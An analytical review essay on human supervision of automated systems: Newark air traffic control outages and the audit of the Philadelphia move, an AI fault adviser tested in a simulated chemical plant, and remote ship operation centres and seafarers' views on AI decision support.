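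These accounts come from individual controllers, who may have disliked the move for other reasons, and their union had opposed it. Still, the accounts describe specific events that an investigator could check. They are also consistent with the Irish trials, where remote controllers found it harder to follow a colleague's work.

Distance did not harm Cooke's drone crews in this way, perhaps because they had used headsets from the start and so did not lose a channel they were used to. Controllers in Westbury could no longer follow some colleagues' work without a call. Representative Laura Gillen told CBS News that having to pick up a phone takes "precious seconds". An average mission score like Cooke's would also not reveal a rare conflict like the one reported over the thunderstorm.

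### New lines, and another failure

The FAA announced several remedies in May 2025:

- three new high-capacity connections between New York and Philadelphia, with fibre-optic cable in place of older lines;
- a temporary backup system for use during the change;
- a STARS hub in Philadelphia, so that the facility would not depend on the feed from New York;
- limits on Newark's traffic, and more controllers.

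By 3 July the new fibre was in service, on two separate paths. The FAA said equipment would continue to work if one path was disrupted, but did not report in that statement that the hub was finished. A local hub would remove one point of failure, but radar antennas and radio transmitters have to be near the traffic they serve, so their signals would still need to travel to Philadelphia.

From June 2025 the FAA limited Newark to 34 arrivals and 34 departures an hour outside construction periods. It later extended the limits to October 2026 and raised the hourly total from 68 to 72. The FAA meant the limits mainly to reduce delays, but they also leave fewer aircraft in the air to keep apart if controllers' screens go blank.

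The facility failed again on 21 September 2026, for much longer. A circuit on the primary line broke down that morning, and when the system tried to switch to the backup, workers discovered that a construction crew had cut its fibre. Controllers had no radar or communications for hours, according to News 12's *Travelers face lingering delays* (2026). No commercial flight landed at Newark between about 9:40 a.m. and 5:20 p.m., and airlines cancelled more than 600 flights there. Technicians had repaired both lines by the evening.

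The report doesn't say when the crew cut the fibre. If they cut it well before the primary circuit failed, an alarm on the idle line could have given the FAA time to reduce traffic or start repairs. Backups need this kind of monitoring because nobody notices a broken one in normal use. *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic* (Ryan, 2026) says the FAA had also deployed a temporary satellite backup after the 2025 outages, but does not say whether it was still in place.

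Two months later, on 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours after a contractor installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. In a preliminary explanation to Congress, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the technician did not know that the fibre line he was connecting had a fault, and forced the configuration through. Bedford said this set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which flooded the network with messages (Wilkinson, 2026, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). The contractor, L3Harris, put more weight on an incompatibility between two types of router. The failure disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic (Associated Press, 2026, *Scrutiny of FAA intensifies after communications meltdown leads to nationwide grounding*).

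Redundancy is still worth having, as the events of 11 May 2025 showed, but it protects controllers only if the spare line and the changeover both work and no single fault can affect both lines. Replacing copper with fibre, one of the main remedies at Newark, carries its own risk during the work.

### The inspector general's audit

Duffy asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to examine the move, and the office announced its audit in July 2025. The report, dated 17 November 2026, does not clearly link the transfer to the outages of April and May 2025, which Brodsky attributes to a faulty communications line. According to the report, telecommunications outages at Philadelphia had risen by 28 per cent since the move. Without more detail, we can't tell whether the additional outages came from the Newark feed or how serious they were.

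Duffy had blamed the previous administration for moving the work without strengthening lines already known to be unreliable. He also thought the FAA should have installed a new radar system in Philadelphia. The audit doesn't settle whether the move was to blame, because a wire can burn out for unrelated reasons and controllers can still lose radar only because they were moved. Similar communications failures in Minneapolis and Dallas suggest that unreliable lines are a wider problem. But because the FAA left STARS in New York, a line failure could cut off radar to the Philadelphia controllers handling Newark's traffic.

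The auditors were more definite about planning and staff, finding that the FAA "did not have a clear plan" to ensure that Philadelphia had enough controllers. According to Bureaucracy Times, the FAA's own oversight staff had raised the lack of a plan as a hazard before the move, objecting that "a timeline on a spreadsheet does not constitute a 'plan'". More than two years after the transfer, 97 operating procedures were still unfinished.

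By October 2025 six of the 12 transferred controllers had retired or left Philadelphia. The facility is now nearly 50 per cent below its staffing target, although the FAA described a "healthy pipeline" of trainees in May 2025. Westbury is also still short of staff. The project has cost nearly $40 million in capital spending, and the auditors expect personnel costs to exceed $30 million.

The FAA has defended its reason for the move, that Westbury could not recruit and train enough people. But at a hearing on 1 December 2026, Bedford told Gillen that he agreed with the report's findings. Gillen wants the Newark controllers back in Westbury, which would put them in a room with their Kennedy and LaGuardia colleagues again and remove the need to send the radar picture to Philadelphia. It would also mean moving them a second time, to a facility that still cannot fill its positions.

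## AI advice in a chemical plant control room

Unlike the controllers at Newark, who had too little information, operators in chemical plants often have too much, because a serious fault can set off hundreds of alarms. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe two accidents in which displays, alarms or procedures failed to support operators. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, overlapping windows on the operators' screen hid critical alarms. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, operators had frequent false alarms and outdated procedures.

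AI could help by identifying the fault behind the alarms and recommending a response. Researchers from Turin and Dublin built such an adviser and tested it in a simulated plant, alongside two simpler remedies. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full data set, which covers 92 volunteers in four groups. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and each ran the plant alone.

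| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | Screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | Screen | Yes |

The same team has published several papers on this experiment. The papers share participants, so they do not independently confirm each other's findings.

### Eighty alarms and three faults

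The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Operators had an overview of the plant on one screen and a detailed diagram of one section, called a *mimic*, on another. A third screen showed the alarms, a production graph and, depending on the group, the procedures and the adviser's suggestions. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. After about 40 minutes of training, each person dealt with three faults in runs of 15 to 18 minutes:

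1. In the *pressure fault*, the automatic control of the methanol tank's pressure fails, and the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
2. In the *supply fault*, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.
3. In the *cooling fault*, a temperature controller fails and many alarms go off. Nobody can repair it from the control room, so the operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the site, and keep the reactor from overheating until the run ends.

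### From a low flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour

The pressure fault shows how the adviser works. Nitrogen fills the space above the methanol in the tank, and more has to flow in as the pump draws methanol out. If the tank holds 100 cubic metres of nitrogen at 101,900 pascals and the pump removes one cubic metre of methanol without any nitrogen replacing it, the same gas fills 101 cubic metres and the pressure drops to about 100,900 pascals. That is below the range of 101,200 to 102,600 pascals that the adviser's model treats as safe. If the pressure keeps falling, air can enter and form a flammable mixture, or the tank can implode.

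The adviser's main component is an *influence diagram*, a network that links measurements, possible faults, decisions and the cost of accidents through probabilities. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built it largely from the physical equations of the plant. It first checks whether the readings fit together:

conflict = log [P(automatic mode) × P(low flow) / P(automatic mode and low flow)]

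In automatic mode the nitrogen flow is normally about 4 cubic metres an hour, so automatic mode and a low flow should rarely occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant is in automatic mode 90 per cent of the time and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, but both are true only 0.1 per cent of the time. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives 0.045, and dividing that by 0.001 gives 45, which has a natural logarithm of 3.8. Any logarithm above zero counts as a conflict.

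The software then looks for a fault that would explain the readings. Say a failed control valve has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the failed valve, automatic mode and low flow occur together 0.09 per cent of the time. Adding the fault to the formula gives 0.000045 / 0.0009 = 0.05, with a logarithm of −3.0. The conflict has disappeared, so the software reports a failed control valve.

Next, it compares possible actions over the following ten minutes, in one-minute steps. For each action, it multiplies the cost of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues used a cost of about $1 million for a tank explosion. The probabilities here are invented, but if leaving the controller in automatic mode gave a 20 per cent chance of an explosion, the expected cost would be $200,000. If a manual flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour cut the chance to 1 per cent,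 the expected cost would be $10,000. In the experiment, the diagram recommended switching to manual and setting the flow within that range.

The diagram can recommend only a range because it divides every quantity into intervals. Finer intervals would make its probability tables too large to compute quickly. A second program, trained by *reinforcement learning*, therefore picks an exact value. It had learned by trial and error in the simulator, where it scored higher the closer it kept the plant to its target values. It proposed 5.6 cubic metres an hour. The operator saw that number because it lies within the diagram's range of 4 to 7. If the program had proposed 8, the operator would have seen only the range.

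This is a sensible way to use a program whose reasoning is hard to inspect, since a strange output can't reach the operator. But it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis by the diagram, because that diagnosis determines both the range and which learned program to consult. In the supply fault, the diagram first identified the control valve as the cause, and corrected this only after checking the flow again ten seconds later.

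The designers also knew the faults in advance. They did not have time to model the whole plant, so they modelled the tank for the first two faults and built a smaller model for the cooling fault. The experiment therefore tested how people use an adviser prepared for the faults they face. A real plant will sometimes have a fault that its adviser was not built to recognise.

### Faster reactions to two of the three faults

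Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had the adviser with 23 who did not. Both groups had coloured alarms and procedures on screen. The timing data come from 21 people in each group.

| Fault | Measure | Without adviser | With adviser | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Reaction time | 276 | 107 | < .01 |
| | Response time | 339 | 259 | .07 |
| Supply | Reaction time | 267 | 63 | < .01 |
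| | Response time | 361 | 155 | < .01 |
| Cooling | Reaction time | 190 | 117 | .14 |
| | Response time | 788 | 680 | .08 |

The paper does not give a unit for its times, but they must be in seconds, because *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines the same measures from the start of the fault and gives the length of a run as 1,080 seconds. Reaction time is how long the operator took to switch the relevant control from automatic to manual. With the adviser, it fell from more than four and a half minutes to under two in the pressure fault, and from about four and a half minutes to one in the supply fault.

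These gains are large, but they may come from early warning rather than from the advice. The adviser could report a fault before the first alarm, while the other group usually had to wait for the alarm. An early warning without a recommendation might have produced much of the same benefit, but the experiment had no group that received only a warning. The adviser also didn't help everyone equally. In the pressure fault, the standard deviation with the adviser was 131 seconds, larger than the average, so some people must have reacted almost at once and others very late.

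In the cooling fault, the shorter response time for people with the adviser (680 seconds, against 788 without it) may be a worse result. *Managing the unexpected* defines response time in this fault as how long the operator kept the temperature under control, so a longer time is better. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, people with the adviser lost control nearly two minutes sooner. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups' overall performance in this fault did not differ either (p = 1.00).

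Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, suggest that the advice helped so little here because operators could not apply it fast enough. Keeping the reactor cool required constant, abrupt changes to the setting. The learned program could calculate each new value immediately, but by the time an operator had read it, entered it and dealt with other alarms, the value had changed again. They conclude that such a program needs to take human delay into account, as AWARE's conflict tool does.

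Abbas and colleagues found that the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups across all three faults. People without the adviser reacted later, but often still in time.

### Less frustration, but no clear drop in workload

In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' study, the groups with and without the adviser did not differ significantly in overall NASA-TLX workload score (p = .59), or in mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or ratings of their own performance. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser (p = .02). These results do not support the abstract's claim that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload.

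Less frustration is a benefit, but it does not mean that people had less work. If the six scales are independent, there is also about an 11 per cent chance of at least one result this strong by luck alone. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also point to a lower heart rate among people with the adviser, but that result was borderline (p = .05 on one test and .09 on another) and based on usable data from only 31 people.

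### Two groups, two sets of questions

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured awareness in two ways. On SART, in which people rate their own awareness after each run, none of the ten items differed significantly between people with and without the adviser. On SPAM, in which they answer questions during the run, people with the adviser scored lower overall (p < .01). They concluded that operators can come to depend too much on the adviser and lose awareness.

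Abbas and colleagues analysed the same experiment but contradict themselves. They report in the abstract and conclusion that the adviser increased awareness, but they warn in the introduction that it may reduce awareness, and both SPAM and SART scores in their results are lower with the adviser. The results should count for more than the abstract, so the paper does not provide evidence that awareness improved.

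The SPAM scores are hard to interpret, though, because the groups did not answer the same questions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* gives the questions, which are paraphrased here for the pressure and supply faults.

| Question | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of these alarms should you check first, and why? | What is the AI system about? |
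| 2 | Why is the low-pressure alarm active, and what will you do? | What did the suggestion concern, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| 3 | What will change in the plant now that you have done this, and why? | The same question |

The researchers rated each spoken answer from 1 to 5. SPAM normally measures how quickly people answer, which depends less on the rater's judgement. The raters must also have known which group each person was in, since it was obvious from the questions.

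The questions also came at different times. Most people heard them around minutes 6, 8 and 12, but the group with the adviser could get the first one as early as minute 2 (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). Someone questioned at minute 2 has had less time to understand a developing fault than someone questioned at minute 6.

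The group with the adviser scored significantly lower on question 1, "What is the AI system about?" This is weak evidence about their awareness of the plant, because someone who answers that question vaguely may still know exactly which alarm matters. The groups did not differ significantly on question 2.

Question 3 provides better evidence because the wording was the same. The group with the adviser scored significantly lower there as well (p < .01), which means they were worse at explaining what their own action would do. This makes sense because someone who sets the flow to 5.6 on the screen's recommendation has not needed to work out how nitrogen affects the pressure, while someone who follows the full procedure has done the troubleshooting first. The different timing and the informed raters could still explain part of the gap. At most, the data show that people with the adviser probably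 understood the effects of their actions less well. They do not show that these people noticed less of what was happening.

### Did the awareness move into the machine?

Suppose an operator using the AI adviser can't explain why the pressure is falling. According to the theory of distributed situation awareness, this may be harmless, because the software holds the diagnosis and the operator can read it when she needs it. A more worrying possible explanation is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which she has stopped following the plant and is only carrying out instructions.

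Using eye tracking and computer logs, Abbas and colleagues found that people with the adviser looked at the suggestions more than the procedures and opened fewer mimics. They may have been getting the same information from a more convenient place, or they may have stopped looking for it. The data fit both explanations. People with the adviser also had fewer alarms, and so less reason to open mimics.

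Within the group that had the AI adviser, people who followed its recommended values more closely had higher SPAM scores. But two of the three questions this group answered were about the adviser, so anyone who had read its suggestions carefully would score well. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that obedient operators stop thinking.

Some of the low scores may have a simpler cause. *Lessons Learnt* describes people who did not immediately notice a suggestion and many who preferred the on-screen procedures. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted and gave up on the adviser. Having two sets of instructions for the same fault confused these people, who were neither relying on the adviser nor mindlessly obeying it.

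To separate these explanations, researchers should ask both groups the same questions about the plant, at the same point in each fault, and have the answers rated by people who don't know which group gave them. They could then vary what is on the screen. If awareness has moved into the machine, operators should answer quickly while they can see the suggestion box and poorly when it is hidden. If they have stopped attending to the plant, they should be slow even with everything visible, because they no longer know where to look.

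Eye tracking could also record whether operators check the pressure and the nitrogen flow between reading a suggestion and acting on it. Abbas and colleagues combined gaze data over long periods into heat maps, which show where people looked but not in what order.

A third test would be to have the software give wrong advice, for example by feeding the diagram a faulty flow reading. This would be less useful for telling the explanations apart, since even an operator who relied on the software for good reasons might be misled. But it is the most important of the three tests for safety, and none of the experiment's scenarios included it.

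### Coloured alarms and procedures on screen

The simpler remedies had mixed results. Comparing groups 1 and 2 shows the effect of colouring alarms red, orange or yellow by priority. People rated the help they got in telling priorities apart higher with colours than without, at 4.4 against 2.8 out of 5 in the pressure fault and 4.1 against 2.2 in the cooling fault.

The effect of the colours on performance depended on the fault. In the pressure fault, the group with colours had fewer alarms (p = .033), and in the supply fault no measure differed significantly. Colours helped most in the cooling fault, which had the most alarms. With colours, fewer people let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = .034), and people kept the temperature under control for longer (p = .002). Amazu and colleagues treat the longer times as a drawback in one passage, but by their own definition longer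 times are an advantage. However, the group with colours set the cooling less accurately (p = .008).

The researchers ran about 30 tests for this comparison and did not correct for the number of tests, so we would expect one or two significant results by chance. But the findings for the cooling fault mostly point in the same direction, and colours plausibly matter more when there are more alarms to sort. Without the colours, some people picked the wrong alarm, followed the wrong procedure and had to start again.

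However, colours did not solve alarm overload. In the cooling fault, the supervisor told operators to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to. Colours can also cause mistakes. The buttons for closing a mimic and for shutting down the whole plant were both blue, and one participant pressed the wrong one.

Moving the procedures from paper to screen (group 2 against group 3) made less difference. In the pressure fault, people with procedures on screen set the valve sooner (p = .029). In the supply fault, fewer of them performed poorly, but fewer also reached the top category. Paper procedures had slightly higher average ratings in all three faults, but the differences were not significant. Screen procedures probably help mainly by making the right page easier to find. Amazu and colleagues recommend having the procedure open automatically when an operator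 double-clicks an alarm, which would make finding it easier still.

A plant manager would benefit most from a comparison between coloured alarms and the adviser, because colours are much cheaper. The experiment does not compare them directly, since everyone with the adviser also had colours. But the results suggest that they help in different situations. Colours had their clearest benefit in the alarm flood, and the adviser in the two simpler faults. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the adviser mainly when operators are too short of time for ordinary procedures. The results do not fit this recommendation well, because the adviser brought no clear improvement in the cooling fault, which put people under the most pressure.

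### Predicting who will fail

Eye trackers and sensors are impractical for daily use, but every control room already records what its operators do. *Managing the unexpected* used such records from 87 of the participants to try to predict correct responses to alarms. The records included reaction times and the number of alarms silenced, alarms acknowledged and mimics opened. A statistical model selected the most informative measures, and a network of probabilities combined them. Some of the measures had predictive value.

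Abbas and colleagues used a *hidden Markov model*, which infers an unobserved state, such as "about to fail", from a sequence of observations. They report 95.8 per cent accuracy for the cooling fault, with warnings well before the failure. They identified which of the model's three states meant failure by comparing the states with runs whose outcomes they already knew. A fairer test would finalise the model before applying it to new people.

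Such predictions could trigger help before an operator gets into trouble, much as CODA tries to do for air traffic controllers. But they could also mistake careful checking for poor awareness. *Managing the unexpected* treats opening many mimics as a possible sign of poor awareness, because one mimic was enough for the task. Abbas and colleagues found that people who thought it important to validate the AI's suggestions also opened more mimics. Software that treated opening many mimics as a sign of poor awareness would therefore offer more automation to operators who were checking the AI's suggestions.

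### From lone students to professional crews

The volunteers knew chemical engineering but had little or no experience of running a plant. Experienced operators might recognise a pressure fault immediately and gain less from the adviser. They might also spot bad advice sooner, or ignore good advice more often. Among the volunteers who had the adviser, Abbas and colleagues observed that those more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the ordinary procedures.

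The experiment also provides little evidence about teams, because each participant worked alone apart from a supervisor in the cooling fault, whom some forgot to call. In a real control room, one operator's understanding affects what others can do. If she can't explain why the nitrogen flow is low, the field operator she sends to the tank may inspect the wrong valve. But a colleague still watching the pressure graph could make up for what she has missed. Adding up individual SPAM scores would not show which of these happens. Researchers would have to record what crew members tell one another and whether the adviser's diagnosis reaches everyone who needs it.

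Experiments in this field often use students. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others in which a support system for nuclear plants reduced both errors and decision time by a quarter. The 32 participants were graduate students, and the experiment did not measure awareness.

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in a more realistic setting, a detailed simulator of a nuclear control room. Crews of two or three, drawn from 33 licensed operators and eight other trained people, responded to a ruptured tube in a steam generator, a fault that requires quick diagnosis and coordination. The researchers recorded gaze and skin conductance and used SAGAT and SART. They were testing a method of estimating awareness, not an AI adviser, so the experiment can't show whether advice makes professionals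 less aware. The same set-up could show this if half the crews had an adviser and all of them answered the same questions.

### When to show the advice

*Lessons Learnt* recommends against showing suggestions immediately. Operators would first try to solve the problem themselves and open the adviser's suggestion only if they needed it. This should keep them thinking about the plant and would remove the confusion of having two sets of instructions on the screen.

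The drawback is that an operator who doesn't know anything is wrong won't ask for advice, and early notice may be the main reason people with the adviser reacted so quickly. It might be better to show the problem at once ("nitrogen flow low although control is automatic") and hide the recommended setting until the operator asks for it or time runs short. She would get the warning early and still have to think about the cause.

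Mietkiewicz and colleagues also suggest adding a "what if" display that shows what would happen after each possible action, which the influence diagram already calculates. An operator who could see the predicted pressure at 4, 5.6 and 7 cubic metres an hour would have some basis for answering question 3, on which the adviser's group did badly. She would also have one more thing to read, so the display would probably be more useful in the pressure fault than in an alarm flood.

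## Ships supervised from shore

Operators in a *remote operation centre* supervise one or more ships from shore through cameras, radar, electronic charts and engine data, and take control when the automation can't cope. If they doubt a reading, they may have nobody on board to check it, whereas an operator in a chemical plant can send somebody to look at the tank. Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls* (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship), note that even well-known autonomous projects, such as the Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, still had crews on board. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments and from interviews about work that is only beginning.

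### Strategic, tactical and direct control

Operators can control a ship at three levels:

- **Strategic:** the operator sets or changes the voyage plan, such as the route and arrival time, and the automation does the rest.
- **Tactical:** the operator orders a manoeuvre, such as a turn of 20 degrees to starboard, and the automation carries it out.
- **Direct:** the operator sets the rudder and thrust.

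Each level of control requires different knowledge. An operator needs to know the weather and traffic over the next few hours for strategic control, and how the ship will respond in the next few seconds for direct control. Her job is hardest when a ship she has been supervising strategically suddenly needs her to steer.

Braga and Fjørtoft describe this change as a sequence of states. In their example, wind above 10 knots or visibility below three nautical miles ends normal operation, and the ship requests help from the centre. If conditions get worse, it calls for direct control. If nobody takes over in time, it enters fallback operation, for example by holding its position.

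For the handover to work, the *maximum response time* must be shorter than the *response deadline*. The maximum response time is how long the operator may need to respond appropriately after the call. The response deadline is the shortest time between the automation detecting a problem and having to start the fallback. Braga and Fjørtoft use 20 seconds for the first and 30 seconds for the second as an example. A ship sailing at 12 knots covers about 185 metres in 30 seconds.

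### One approach to a berth

This invented port call is based on the stages Braga and Fjørtoft describe. A small container ship arrives with one technician on board. At the pilot boarding place, where a pilot would normally climb aboard, a pilot on shore joins by data link. Vessel traffic services monitor ships in the port and advise them, much as a control tower does at an airport, but they usually do not give direct orders.

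| Stage | Control | Shore operator knows | Automation holds | Others know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00, open water | Strategic | Berth and arrival time | Courses of nearby ships | Traffic services: a tanker will leave at 14:40 |
| 14:30, pilot boarding place | Tactical | The agreed passage plan | Wind, depth and speed | Pilot: the current pushes ships towards the east bank |
| 14:45, channel | Tactical | Which side the tanker will pass | The tanker's radar track | Technician: the bow thruster sounds rough |
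| 15:10, berth | Direct | Camera view of the quay | Distance to the quay | Tug crew: the strain on the tow line |

The bow thruster pushes the front of the ship sideways, and the operator will need it at full power at 15:10. At 14:45 its temperature is normal and no alarm has sounded. On a crewed ship, the engineer would probably mention the thruster's noise to the captain. Here the technician has to realise that the operator on shore needs to know about it, and call her. Unless he does, the pilot won't know to order a second tug, and the operator will begin berthing with a plan that relies on a failing thruster.

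Braga and Fjørtoft want ports to standardise the digital exchange of information such as berth coordinates and tug assignments. This would help with everything the planners can list in advance but wouldn't cover the noise. They also make the centre the main point of contact for traffic and port services, so almost every message passes through the shore operator. This wheel structure worked badly for Sørensen's students but well in the electricity grid's control room.

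On a conventional ship, the pilot and traffic services generally advise and the captain decides. Braga and Fjørtoft expect the captain's duties to move to a centre on shore, with only one centre responsible for a ship at a time. People who work on ferries are less sure who will be in charge.

### What navigators and engineers lose ashore

For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (2026), Man and Persson visited ferries, remote operation centres and other maritime workplaces, mainly in the Nordic countries. They observed and interviewed 44 professionals, 27 with a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical roles. Earlier research had concentrated on navigation. For example, Man and colleagues published studies in 2015 and 2018 on remote ship monitoring and the loss of "ship sense", the feel for a vessel that seafarers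 get from its vibration and movement.

The engineers described a similar loss. On board, they could hear an abnormal sound or smell burning insulation before any reading crossed its alarm threshold, but on shore they would have to wait for the sensors, which are not always reliable. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of their alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. Electric ferries also have to charge during short stops, and the automatic charging connections often failed. An operator who watches only the ship's course would miss many of these faults.

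Designers can restore some of these cues. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built a workstation with a 225-degree panorama, directional sound and vibration, and tested it with a small autonomous ferry. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports substantially better awareness and lower mental load, but gives no figures. A microphone in the engine room could also transmit the sound of the rough bow thruster, but someone on shore would need to know how the thruster normally sounds to recognize the problem.

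More equipment can also make the job harder. At one centre, Man and Persson saw up to 13 screens at a single workstation. The connection dropped during one of their visits. Remote pilotage specialists told them that a delay of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres.

The people interviewed disagreed about who should have control. Some navigators wanted those on board to keep control of manoeuvres for now, while an engineer at a remote centre wanted the centre to have control from the start and pass it to the ship only when necessary. One company planned to transfer responsibility gradually but had barely defined how to hand over control. In an emergency, each side might wait for the other, or both might act.

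The study is good evidence of what experienced people think designers have overlooked. It doesn't show how often these problems would cause accidents, because many of the centres are still at the planning stage. The two researchers work for ABB, which sells automation and electrical systems for ships, although their findings do little to promote remote operation.

### One ship or several

Companies have a strong reason to give each operator several ships. One remote-operation company told Man and Persson that crews account for 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs on short routes. Moving one captain from each ship to a desk on shore would save little of that. Another company imagined two navigators and one engineer supervising four to six ferries. Years earlier, the European project MUNIN had suggested that each operator supervise at most six ships.

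In a controlled experiment published in 2024, Erik Veitch and colleagues tested how the number of ships affects operators' performance. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Participants performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. How well they took over also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and a lack of decision support made the difficulties worse. The experiment therefore does not support assigning six ships to one operator.

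Other research suggests that 20 seconds is too short. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on highly automated inland vessels, which found that takeovers can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. In a survey about merchant ships, the estimates were in minutes, partly because people had to walk to the controls. Under the limits in Braga and Fjørtoft's example, the ship might often be in fallback operation before the operator was ready.

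The risk that several ships will need the operator at once grows faster than the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs her full attention for six minutes in every hour, at random times. With three ships, two or more will need her at once for about 1.7 minutes an hour. With six ships, this rises to nearly seven minutes. In practice the overlap would probably be longer, because fog or strong wind affects every ship in the area at the same time.

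A sensible limit on the number of ships per person would therefore depend on what the ships are doing. One person might supervise several in open water, but only one that is berthing. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator takes over the rest of the fleet when a colleague must handle a critical event. Participants worried that this arrangement would become fragile with more ships. The backup operator also needs time to understand the situation, as controllers do when they take over an unfamiliar airport.

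The opposite problem is boredom. Many of the ferry crossings last only 10 to 30 minutes and follow the same route each time, so an operator may have little to do between emergencies. Giving her a second ship might keep her alert, but she could then mistake one ship's battery level or traffic for the other's, the error that Meyer and Fricke observed with airports.

### Showing why the ship will turn

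Transparency should help an operator who has to take over, because it shows her what the automation was trying to do. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) divides this information into layers: what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do.

Suppose a fishing vessel with its nets out approaches a motor ship from the left, and the ship's automation misclassifies it as an ordinary motor vessel. An ordinary motor vessel in that position would have to give way, but under the international collision rules a motor ship must normally keep clear of a vessel that is fishing. An operator who sees only the decision, "keep course", has little reason to object. If the display also shows "motor vessel" and "other ship gives way", she can compare these with the camera picture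 and spot the mistake.

Koen van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then developed such displays in workshops with five. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) describes the main experiment, in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment examined the effects of the amount of information disclosed and the complexity of the situation.

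In his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe found that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. He concludes that transparency is important for safe supervision. The workload result is encouraging because transparent displays could burden a busy person with more to read.

However, the navigators' task was to interpret the display. An operator in a centre first has to notice that one of her ships needs attention, then find time to read about it. With three ships, she might face three sets of explanations. The result supports making the reasons available, but it doesn't show that a centre should display them all the time. As a compromise, a centre could reasonably keep the planned path and the type of each nearby vessel in view, and show the rest on request.

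### A vest that points to the hazard

Operators could also receive some information through touch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 students and researchers, who monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone, but no ships. In each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on the one being monitored. Participants saw them on screens, felt their directions through a vibrating vest with the screens off, or had both. They then rated their awareness with SART and their workload with the NASA-TLX.

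| Vehicle | Information | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| | Vest | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| | Both | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone | Screens | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| | Vest | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| | Both | 21.5 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness higher with the vest, whether or not they also had the screens (p < .001 for the type of information). Workload did not change significantly (p = .46), although a modest increase could easily have gone undetected in a sample of 18. Monitoring the drone was harder in every condition, probably because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight on the ground.

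The vest indicated each hazard's direction, which participants with only the screens had to find themselves. An arrow on the screen might have worked just as well, so the benefit can't be attributed to touch alone. Like other SART ratings, these are also limited because people don't know what they missed. Participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards after each trial, but Wang and colleagues analyse only the ratings. Scoring those reports would show whether the vest made people more aware or only more confident.

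For ships, the most promising use of vibration would be an alert that directs the operator's attention to the correct vessel and the correct side of it. The trials lasted seconds, so they can't show whether people would still notice the vibrations after a long, quiet shift.

### What ships' officers think of an AI assistant

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants saw still images of a simple encounter between ships, then a more crowded one. A simulated assistant recommended an action and showed how much speed and rudder had influenced its decision.

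Trust was moderate and did not differ significantly between the two situations (p = .94). Participants found the output easy to understand, but they mostly said it had not changed what they intended to do. This isn't surprising, since the assistant was always right and their own decisions generally were too. The survey therefore can't show whether they would have caught a bad recommendation or followed it.

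In their written comments, some expected the assistant to give young officers confidence and save time. Others feared that an officer "would stop thinking by himself", or that juniors would never learn to judge traffic. They also asked what would happen if a sensor failed or somebody faked the GPS signal. The loss of skills would appear later in a remote centre than on a ship, because the centre's first operators will have learned their trade at sea and their successors may not have.

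Only 66 of the 166 people who opened the survey completed it, and they may have been more interested in the technology than those who did not. They also answered as officers on a ship's bridge, where they could check by looking out of the window.

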